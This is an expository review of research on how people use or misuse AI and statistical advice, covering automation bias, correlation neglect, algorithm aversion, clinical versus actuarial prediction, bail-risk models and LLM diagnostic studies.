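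In Anna and Ben's case, suppose that 80 of the 1,000 images are blurred and contain 54 of the system's 100 errors, while the other 920 contain 46. A rational doctor who knew this and had no other clues would override the system on all 80 blurred images and no others, because its error rate is above half only for those. This would correct 54 errors and introduce 26, raising the score from 900 to 928.

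Anna overrides the system 120 times. With that many overrides, she would do best to reverse it on all 80 blurred images and on 40 clear ones. On average, two of the 40 extra overrides would be right and 38 wrong, for a score of 892, which is 36 below the ideal. Anna actually falls 48 short, so she loses 36 cases by overriding too often and another 12 by choosing the wrong cases. Ben overrides 80 times, which is the ideal number, so his whole shortfall of eight cases comes from choosing the wrong cases to override. Telling Anna to override less would help her a lot, but Ben needs a better way to spot the system's errors.

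### What the person has to add

A person can be right to override a system when they have information it lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. Even if the formula is very accurate, anyone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore it. Researchers still call such exceptions broken-leg cases.

A person can also improve on the system's decisions by knowing when it tends to fail, even without knowing more about the case. That knowledge has to be fairly specific. If a system's accuracy drops from 90 to 70 percent on images from an old scanner, the doctor should be more careful with those images, but reversing the system's answer on all of them would add errors because it is still right on most.

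The potential benefit of advice depends on what the person and the AI each already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes this benefit as the value of the advice's new information minus a penalty for using it badly. Someone who used advice perfectly would never be worse off on average for receiving it, since they could always ignore it. If a person does worse with AI advice than alone, the penalty must have exceeded the value of the information.

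A disease that affects one person in 1,000 illustrates the value of new information. The doctor and the software each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If only one of them has examined the patient and raises a flag, the probability of disease is 6.5 percent. If both raise a flag and their errors are independent, it is 83.1 percent. Two flags might therefore justify a risky treatment that one flag could not. However, if the software merely repeats what the doctor saw in the same X-ray, the probability stays at 6.5 percent.

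### No free lunch

A fixed rule for settling disagreements between a person and a system, such as "follow whoever is more confident", can do worse than the less accurate of the two. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that every such rule does so in some situation, unless it essentially always follows the same side. They assume that both sides give well-calibrated probabilities, that the goal is to get as many yes-or-no answers right as possible, and that the rule uses only the two probabilities.

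An invented example with 450 patients shows how this can happen.

| Patients | Doctor's probability of illness | Software's probability of illness | Truth | More confident side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 90% | 90% | Ill | Right |
| 40 | 90% | 20% | Healthy | Wrong |
| 40 | 20% | 90% | Healthy | Wrong |
| 10 | 20% | 20% | Ill | Wrong |

The doctor and the software are both perfectly calibrated. Of the 400 patients to whom the doctor gives 90 percent, 360 are ill, and of the 50 to whom she gives 20 percent, ten are ill; the software's figures are the same. Each alone classifies 400 patients correctly, but following whichever is more confident classifies only 360 correctly. Averaging the probabilities fails in the same way, because the average of 90 and 20 percent is 55 percent, which still classifies the patient as ill. Both methods fail because a probability of 90 percent is reliable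 across all the patients who receive it, but not among those on whom the doctor and the software disagree.

The theorem makes an exception for certainty. When a calibrated side gives a probability of exactly 0 or 100 percent, it is always right, so following it is safe. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one side make the decisions and the other step in only for obvious mistakes.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that combining opinions usually fails. A doctor can also look at the patient instead of just comparing two numbers. Peng and colleagues say that successful methods rely either on independent errors or on data about how the two sides behave together. In the example, someone who had studied past disagreements would know to answer "healthy" whenever the two sides differ, and would get 440 patients right.

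### When nobody knows how good the system is

Such data seldom exist for a new model or a new task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can still be sure of benefiting from the system's advice. In their basic model, the person and the system each estimate the same quantity, with normally distributed errors. The person knows how accurate their own estimates are and can compare them with the system's, but knows only a minimum for how closely the system's estimates follow the truth.

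If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, giving the advice a small, cautious weight will reduce the average squared error. If the errors are positively correlated, so that both sides tend to be wrong in the same direction, the person can be sure of an improvement only when

γ < δ × N.

Here γ is the largest possible covariance between the two errors, δ is the smallest possible covariance between the system's estimates and the truth, and N is the share of the variance in the person's estimates that is noise. An expert has a small N, so even a slight tendency to share the system's errors removes the guarantee, while a poor judge's larger N allows more shared error. If the person knew exactly how good the system was, almost any new information would help, so uncertainty about the system's quality is enough to make complementarity much harder.

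Byun and Wilder found that human and LLM prediction errors were positively correlated in forecasting and social science. Telling the models to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

### Correlation neglect

Correlation neglect is the error of treating the system's agreement as independent confirmation when the person and the system are drawing on the same evidence. The doctor in the example above would commit it if software flagged the same shadow on the same X-ray and she then put the patient's risk at 83 percent. Her evidence would justify only 6.5 percent. In Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), Amine Bennouna, who helped develop a model of this error, compares the effect to an echo chamber.

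*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), mostly by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), presents that model in full. A worker has to answer a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely at the start. The worker and the AI each have some evidence. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the worker already has. A worker who ignores the overlap multiplies the AI's evidence by a trust factor, β, and adds the result to their own evidence. The AI's evidence gets full weight when β = 1 and half weight when β = 0.5.

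Such a worker does worse with the AI than alone if

λ > 1 − β/2 and τ_A < τ_H × (β + 2λ − 2) / β,

where τ_A and τ_H measure how informative the AI's and the worker's evidence is. At full trust, the first part means that more than half of the AI's evidence is old news to the worker. If the overlap is 90 percent, the AI must be at least 80 percent as informative as the worker to avoid doing harm. At half trust, 60 percent is enough. Some distrust therefore protects a worker who counts evidence twice. But when the AI is strong, the same distrust wastes good evidence, and the AI alone soon does better than the pair.

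In this model, the harm to accuracy is small. According to the paper's formula, a worker who is right 80 percent of the time alone drops to about 79 percent when they fully trust an AI that is 40 percent as informative, with an overlap of 90 percent. Overconfidence may do more damage, because a worker who feels certain has no reason to order another test. Under the theorem for workers who completely ignore the overlap, the pair can do worse than the worker or worse than the AI, but not worse than both, which contradicts another claim in Infobae's article.

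Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset from an online experiment. Participants answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing an answer from GPT-4o or a small Llama model. Their accuracy rose from 61 to 82 percent, but they gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight that a perfectly rational person would. Participants who used GPT-4o were right 85 percent of the time, while GPT-4o alone was right 88 percent of the time.

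This is weak evidence about correlation neglect. The estimated overlap was 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for Llama, far below the level at which double-counting does harm in the theoretical model, and the data ruled out complete neglect. Undertrust was the clearer problem. The gain of 2.6 percentage points that Infobae attributes to adjusting trust came from a simulation, not from a change in participants' behaviour. The simulated rule followed GPT-4o in 92 percent of disagreements, while participants had followed it in 70 percent. With Llama, the simulated rule did 1.4 points worse than the participants, who could read and judge Llama's reasoning.

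The two errors can also occur together. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap between those predictions and their own information, according to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026).

### When it makes sense to check less

So far, using advice well has cost nothing. In practice, checking takes time, and a person who accepts advice unchecked may be making a sensible choice. Let e be the probability that the advice is wrong, d the chance that a check would catch the mistake, L the harm from a mistake that nobody catches, and c the cost of a check. If checks never introduce new mistakes, checking is worthwhile when

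e × d × L > c.

A hypothetical clerk uses software that is right on 99 percent of insurance claims. Checking a claim takes five minutes and catches 80 percent of mistakes, and a missed mistake takes four hours to sort out later. The average check then saves 0.01 × 0.8 × 240, or about 1.9 minutes, which is less than the five minutes it takes, so the clerk would do better to accept every answer. Checking is even less worthwhile if the clerk sometimes changes right answers to wrong ones.

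Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, criticise the usual definition of complementarity for leaving out the effort involved. If the system alone gets 900 cases right, a human-AI pair that gets 901 right meets the definition just as well as one that gets 990, even if the extra case took weeks of work. They argue that researchers should aim for efficient complementarity and report the effort alongside the gain. A design that requires constant monitoring may just give its users more work.

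The clerk's reasoning fails if the mistakes harm someone else. Five minutes of checking may not be worthwhile to avoid a 1 percent risk of four hours of office work, but it is worthwhile to avoid the same risk of a family losing its home. The calculation has to include everyone's losses, and the person who does the checking often has little reason to count other people's.

It also fails if the average accuracy doesn't apply to the case at hand. Software that is right on 99 percent of claims may be wrong on half of those that involve an unusual policy, and the clerk should check these even if the rest can go through. People don't always make this distinction. Capraro and his colleagues asked participants about small visual details in films, choosing questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. IBM reports that participants without the AI answered 27.5 percent correctly, and those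 with access to it only 9.2 percent. Participants with the AI were also much less likely to decline to answer. Because the questions were chosen to mislead, these figures don't show how often AI advice does harm in ordinary use.

Finally, the clerk's estimate of the software's accuracy can go out of date. If an update reduced the accuracy from 99 to 90 percent, each check would save about 19 minutes, but a clerk who had stopped checking would not find out. Checking one claim in 20 at random would solve much of this problem and take an average of 15 seconds per claim. In every 1,000 claims, the clerk would normally find at most one mistake before the update and about four after it.

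## Comparisons of people and models on the same cases

How much weight a system's advice deserves depends partly on whether the system is more accurate than the person. The most direct test is to have both judge the same cases separately and count how often each is right. Psychologists were running such tests decades before machine learning, using formulas simple enough to work out by hand.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

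Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compares two ways of combining information about a person, such as test scores and life history, to make a prediction. An expert weighs the information in their head in clinical prediction, while statistical prediction uses a formula or table. About 20 studies had tested both by 1954, and statistical prediction did at least as well as the experts in every one, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

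*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) drew much the same conclusion from nearly 100 studies. In one example, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 psychologists, some still in training, to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a long personality questionnaire. Goldberg's rule added three of the questionnaire's scales, subtracted two others and classified the patient as psychotic if the result was 45 or more. The rule was right for 70 percent of 861 patients. The psychologists averaged 62 percent, and the best reached 67 percent.

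In the largest count, which covers 136 studies of human health and behaviour, Grove and Meehl report that the formula was clearly more accurate than the clinicians in 64 studies, about equal in another 64, and clearly less accurate in eight. They found no type of task or expert that the eight had in common, and suspected that the results came from a mixture of chance and extra information that only the clinicians had received. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a later review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

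The advantage of formulas over experts is consistent but fairly small, and in many studies there was none. But even a tie is a good result for a formula, because it takes seconds to apply and an expert's time is expensive.

Formulas do well mainly because they are consistent. Goldberg's rule always gives the same answer for the same scores, while a psychologist's answer may depend on how tired they are or which patient they saw last. The exact weights matter less than one might expect. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* distinguishes proper linear models, whose weights are the best fit to the data, from improper ones, whose weights come from a cruder method, such as putting all the inputs on the same scale and weighting them equally. Improper models can still predict better than experts, provided someone has chosen sensible inputs and knows whether each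 one raises or lowers the prediction.

A model of an expert's judgements can be more accurate than the expert. For example, a researcher can fit a formula to a psychologist's past judgements without using the patients' true diagnoses. The formula copies the psychologist's general approach, including its mistakes, but leaves out day-to-day variation in how the psychologist applies it.

One objection is that experts can spot broken-leg cases, in which a rare fact outside the formula makes its prediction wrong, and a study that gives experts and the formula only the same test scores can't show how often they do. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so they introduce more errors than they correct. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the information included an interview,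 which is where one would expect them to pick up a decisive fact.

### Why bail decisions are hard to compare

Bail is a good test of the objection because the judge sees much more than the model does. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the decision depends heavily on what the defendant would do if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide the information into three parts. The judge and the model both see recorded facts, such as age, charges and criminal history. Only the judge sees other relevant facts, such as a gang tattoo or signs of remorse. The judge also sees things that predict little or nothing but still make an impression, such as the defendant's demeanour.

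Instead of studying decisions in court, many researchers run online experiments in which ordinary people read short descriptions of defendants and predict who will reoffend, with mixed results. In a well-known 2018 experiment by Dressel and Farid, participants did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. However, they were told the right answer after every case, which judges are not, and participants in experiments without this feedback did considerably worse. The descriptions also contain only relevant facts in a tidy format, so they leave out much of the noise that may mislead real judges.

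Court records are more realistic, but they show only how released defendants behaved, not what jailed defendants would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions the system is supposed to improve.

Assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts can make a model look better than it is. Suppose two men have the same age, charge and record, and the judge jails one because he has just told his lawyer that he is leaving the country. The model doesn't have this information, so it gives both men the same low score and recommends releasing both. A researcher who assumes that both are equally likely to return will underestimate the risk of following that recommendation.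 Stevenson and Doleac (2024) used a similar assumption to study a sentencing tool in Virginia, and their simulation suggested that following the tool would have reduced imprisonment and slightly increased reoffending.

Judges may also have aims besides preventing the outcome that the model predicts, which researchers call the omitted payoffs problem. For example, a judge may release a mother despite a high risk that she will miss her hearing, because nobody else can look after her children. If she then misses it, the judge may have estimated the risk accurately and accepted it. A researcher who counted the release as a mistake would then be treating a difference in values as a prediction error.

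### How Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with a model

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, avoided much of the selective labels problem. They first trained a model on released defendants from New York City, whose behaviour was on record. The model combined many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

They then used the largely random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges released many more defendants than others, but strict and lenient judges saw similar people on average, even in characteristics that nobody recorded, such as tattoos and remorse. The researchers could therefore start with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, let the model choose some of them to jail, and stop when the jailing rate matched that of the stricter judges. These invented figures show the comparison.

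| Per 100 defendants | Lenient judges | Strict judges | Lenient judges, then the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailed | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Released | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| Released and missed court | 18 | 14 | 11 |

The strict judges jailed ten more people than the lenient judges did, which prevented four missed hearings. Jailing the ten people chosen by the model instead would have prevented seven. The records show how those ten behaved because the lenient judges had released them.

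This comparison can only test the effect of jailing more people. It can't show what would happen if the model released defendants whom even the most lenient judges had jailed. For these defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated outcomes under a range of assumptions about how much information the judges had that the model did not.

The omitted payoffs problem was smaller than it would be for sentencing, because the law required these judges to consider only the defendant's risk, not punishment. The researchers also checked whether concerns about violent crime, racial inequality, or defendants' jobs and families could explain the judges' apparent mistakes, and the model's advantage remained.

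In one simulation, the model reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as the judges had. In another, it jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. A city could not achieve both results in full. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, although every category of crime fell in the simulations, including violent crime. Racial disparities could fall at the same time. Both percentages are upper figures and assume that the model replaces the judges.

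Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 percent. Stricter judges jailed additional people from all levels of predicted risk rather than concentrating on the riskiest. Judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people charged with something minor and were too harsh on low-risk people charged with something serious.

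As in the older research, a model that merely predicted the judges' own decisions did better than the judges, so inconsistency explains at least part of their errors. In one experiment on bail, a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the judges. Using few facts is probably not the problem in itself, because simple risk scores also use few factors but apply them the same way every time.

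### How many judges make systematic mistakes

Kleinberg and colleagues still had to assume what judges were trying to achieve. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, used the same records but allowed for a wider range of aims. Roughly, the method tests whether a judge's decisions could be explained by accurate beliefs about risk and some reasonable set of priorities. If they can't, the judge must be misjudging the risk.

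Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of the judges make systematic mistakes of this kind. This is a share of judges, not of bail decisions, and it is a minimum because it excludes any judge whose decisions could be explained by unusual priorities.

Replacing judges with a model only where they made such mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to them. Replacing them everywhere gave ambiguous results that depended on how bad one considers crime compared with detention. These findings support a more cautious conclusion than the headline figures from Kleinberg and colleagues, and they fit better with the broken-leg objection, since some judges may know things that are worth keeping in the decision.

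### The tools that courts actually use

No court used the model that Kleinberg and colleagues built, and the simpler scores that courts do use are only modestly accurate. Desmarais and colleagues found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools. A review of nine sentencing tools, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, reported AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. An older analysis of 68 studies from 13 countries found an average AUC of 0.66 for criminal offending in general, which means the tools ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender about two times in three.

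More advanced models might not help much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Studies comparing machine learning with older methods of predicting crime have mixed results. Machine learning has its greatest advantage with images, sound and text, which contain complicated patterns, but a typical risk tool has only a few inputs, such as age and previous convictions.

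These tools can also be less accurate than judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared the Public Safety Assessment with judges who decided without it on the choice between cash bail and release on a signature alone. The tool's recommendations had a higher overall error rate and more false alarms, so following them would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often. A result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both predict the behaviour of people awaiting trial.

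A tool's errors may also fall unevenly on different groups, and when the groups reoffend at different rates, no realistic tool can meet every common measure of fairness. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in group A reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in group B. A tool flags 500 people in A and 200 in B. In both groups, 60 percent of flagged people reoffend, so a flag means the same thing, and the tool flags 60 percent of those who reoffend. But it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in A who do not reoffend, or 40 percent, and only 80 of the 800 in B, or 10 percent. Equalising these false-alarm rates would make the groups differ on one of the other two measures, unless the tool made no mistakes. Desmarais and colleagues found similar predictive validity across racial groups in most of 11 studies, but that finding rests mainly on what a score means in each group, so false-alarm rates could still differ.

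### Language models and physicians

With large language models, researchers can make these comparisons on tasks that no simple formula could perform. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Microsoft, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. Each case starts with a short description of a patient. The physician or model then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis.

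OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models at the time, was right in about 79 percent of cases. With additional software that made it work like a panel of doctors, it reached 80 percent. Experienced physicians from the United States and Britain, who worked on a subset of the cases, averaged 20 percent. On its own, o3 also ordered far more tests than the physicians did, at an average cost of about $7,850 per case compared with about $2,960 for the physicians. With the panel software, the cost fell to about $2,400.

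The gap is so large partly because of the test's design. The physicians were generalists who were not allowed to consult colleagues, books or search engines, which they would normally do with a puzzling patient. The journal publishes these cases because they are unusual, and every patient had something to diagnose. The test therefore didn't measure how often the model would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold. The result is good evidence that a language model can solve hard written cases, but much weaker evidence of how well it would do with the usual patients in a clinic.

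### From better predictions to better decisions

In all these comparisons, the person and the model work separately. The simulated gains in New York assume that the model decides who goes to jail. If a judge sees its prediction and keeps the final say, the result depends on which recommendations the judge overrides. Overriding them because of a serious current charge may bring back the mistakes that the model avoided, but a judge who notices a fact that is missing from the model's data and really does change the risk may do better than the model alone.

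A predictor that is more accurate than the people it advises can still make little difference to their decisions. When Goldberg's psychologists could see his rule's answer for each patient, most of them improved a little, but every one of them would have done better by always following the rule. A less accurate predictor can also make little difference. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, had no significant effect on judges' error rates in a randomised trial in Wisconsin.

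## Controlled experiments on how people use advice

To find out why people like Goldberg's psychologists misuse good advice, researchers have to control the advice. In an experiment, they can choose which cases come with a wrong suggestion, give some participants no suggestions, and count each group's errors.

### Two kinds of error in a flight simulator

In Skitka's flight simulator experiment, students with an automated aid missed many events that it failed to announce (errors of omission) and followed about two-thirds of its wrong recommendations (errors of commission). Students had to keep watching the gauges while nothing seemed to be happening to catch an unannounced event, but they could catch a wrong recommendation by checking the right gauge once, when the recommendation appeared. A lapse in watching therefore can't fully explain why they followed most of the wrong recommendations.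 They either skipped the check or saw the contradiction and sided with the aid.

*Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that professional pilots also made both kinds of error. Telling some pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Some pilots also remembered seeing cues that had never appeared, apparently because they expected those cues to accompany the aid's message.

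### Medical experts and planted errors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether radiologists make similar mistakes. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and showed them a suggested rating for each one that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

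| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are very large, but they don't measure how much accuracy the radiologists lost because of the advice. Measuring that would require their ratings of the same mammograms without any suggestion, which the published figures don't include. Right suggestions probably raised the figures in the first column and wrong ones probably lowered those in the second, by unknown amounts. Some of the wrong ratings may also have differed from the AI's suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a similar experiment in breast imaging, counted an answer as automation bias only if it matched the AI's wrong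 suggestion.

In the first column, radiologists shown a correct suggestion still gave a different rating about one time in five. If the figures cover the 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 25 correctly, while accepting every suggestion would have given them 28. They both over-relied and under-relied on the suggestions in the same session. The very experienced group rated between 28 and 29 correctly, about the same as the suggestions alone.

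*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings with and without AI, a comparison the mammography figures lack. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with the false mark on the screen. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers. The groups were tiny, but in this experiment the false marks clearly changed what inexperienced readers concluded.

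Training in how to use AI does not seem to solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose within 75 minutes. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI answers critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half the doctors and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half.

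Doctors who received the altered recommendations scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. This is an average over all six cases, so if the three unaltered recommendations had the same effect in both groups, the gap on the altered ones was about 28 points. Every doctor had access to GPT-4o's recommendations, so the trial can't show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have alone. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) went on to test a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

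People sometimes accept an answer they distrust. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases each, with a recommendation for each case that they could accept or reject. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. Participants trusted the wrong ones less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment for other factors. They still accepted the wrong ones half the time (374 of 748 responses), and they rejected the right ones 16 percent of the time. The participants came from a paid online panel, and the researchers did not verify their qualifications.

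### Errors from a working model

In all these experiments except the one with brain scans, the researchers wrote or chose the errors themselves. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a working model's own errors instead. In this study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, which matters because some genetic tests are reliable only if a sample contains enough tumour cells. The experts first made their estimates alone and then, at least two weeks later, saw the same images with the model's predictions. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

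When the experts had no time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with AI advice. But the advice looked less helpful when the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 percent, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. The experts switched to the model's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 assisted estimates, which corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Average error can fall while more estimates land on the wrong side, because a small change near 25 percent barely affects the average but can reverse the decision.

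Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7 percent. That is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the model was right or the expert was already wrong, so that no right answer could be lost to a wrong prediction. The rate estimates how often such errors occur overall, but it doesn't measure how well experts resist a wrong prediction. If, hypothetically, experts who were right at first saw a wrong prediction 150 times, they would have given up their right answer in 25 percent of those cases.

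The advice may also have caused fewer than 38 errors. Experts who estimate the same image twice often give different answers, and some would have crossed the 25 percent line on a second look without any AI. The experiment had no control group that made both estimates alone, which could have shown how often this happens.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer a hard question. A doctor who says "I don't know" can order another test or ask a colleague, which is often the best choice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments, with 3,132 participants, on how AI affects this choice. Accuracy figures from these experiments appeared earlier, in the discussion of when to check advice. Participants got six questions about film details, such as what colour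 the turtle is in the animated film *Momo*, and could always leave an answer blank or say they didn't know.

The researchers used a small language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got these questions wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, participants could query the model live. In later experiments, they saw wrong answers that the researchers had saved. In the last three experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table shows how often participants declined to answer.

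| Experiment | No AI, no money at stake | AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: saved answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the stakes at every question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer always on screen | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

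With money at stake, a guess pays off on average only if it has a better than even chance of being right. Few participants were that accurate, with or without AI, so most would have earned more by declining more often. The AI made their losses much larger. In the second experiment, participants with money at stake and no AI were right 33 percent of the time and declined 21 percent of the time, losing an average of about 8 cents over the six questions. With AI, they were right 17 percent of the time and declined only 2 percent of the time, and they lost about 38 cents.

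Without AI or money at stake, participants rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and were right 28 percent of the time, so their confidence was fairly realistic. With AI, their confidence rose to 76 while their accuracy fell to 10 percent.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was almost always wrong. But the participants didn't know that, because nobody told them how accurate the tool was or whether their answers were right. Someone who has had good experiences with chatbots might reasonably expect a useful answer. More capable models, including GPT-5.5, often answered these questions correctly, although all those tested failed on the hardest one. The experiments are therefore much better evidence about what happens when people misjudge a tool's reliability than about whether using AI is irrational in general.

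The results show that participants gave up some answers they would otherwise have got right. The number of right answers fell by about two-thirds when no money was at stake. It would have stayed the same if the AI had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong guesses.

### Rejecting good advice

Other experiments found that people can rely too little on models. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do based on their applications. Participants then chose whether to bet on a statistical model or on human judgement, usually their own. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human forecaster. People seem to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a model's.

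Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) called the reverse pattern "algorithm appreciation". In several of their experiments, people made an estimate, received numerical advice and could then revise their estimate. Everyone received the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. According to Rosbach and colleagues, they moved about 45 percent of the way towards algorithmic advice on average, while people typically move about 30 percent of the way towards advice in general. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which reduced their accuracy.

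The two findings are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues let people watch the model fail and then made them choose between it and a human, whereas Logg and colleagues let people combine both opinions and gave them no feedback on the algorithm's mistakes. A weight of 0.45 is also below the 0.5 that would be best for two equally accurate, independent estimates, so people can give an algorithm more weight than a human advisor and still use it too little.

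Medical professionals often underuse AI. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history made their assessments more accurate, but on average the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also tended to treat them as independent of their own information when the two were correlated, an error called correlation neglect. Küper and colleagues (2025) also found that their 223 participants relied little on AI.

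Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some doctors access to GPT-4 for written cases while others used only conventional resources. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and the others 74 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance, according to *Augmentation or erosion*. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so the doctors who had access to it gained little of its advantage.

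The timing of the advice may explain part of the disagreement between experiments. In the knee study described in the section on theory, radiologists committed to an answer before they saw the advice and mostly kept their answer, even when the advice was right. The nurses and physicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment saw the case together with the recommendation, which they only had to accept or reject. Committing to an answer first gives people something to defend, and people who start from the system's answer may never form their own.

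### Where information gets lost in a conversation

When the advice comes from a chatbot, its quality also depends on what the user types. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine themselves in medical situations at home. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use, which for most meant a search engine or their own knowledge.

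When given the full written scenario, the three models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average. Each of the three groups of people using a model did so in at most 34.5 percent of cases, significantly less often than the control group. The models alone correctly identified what to do next 56.3 percent of the time. People using a model did so in at most 44.2 percent of cases, about the same as the control group.

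The researchers could trace where the information disappeared because they had the transcripts. The table shows how often each model named a relevant condition.

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

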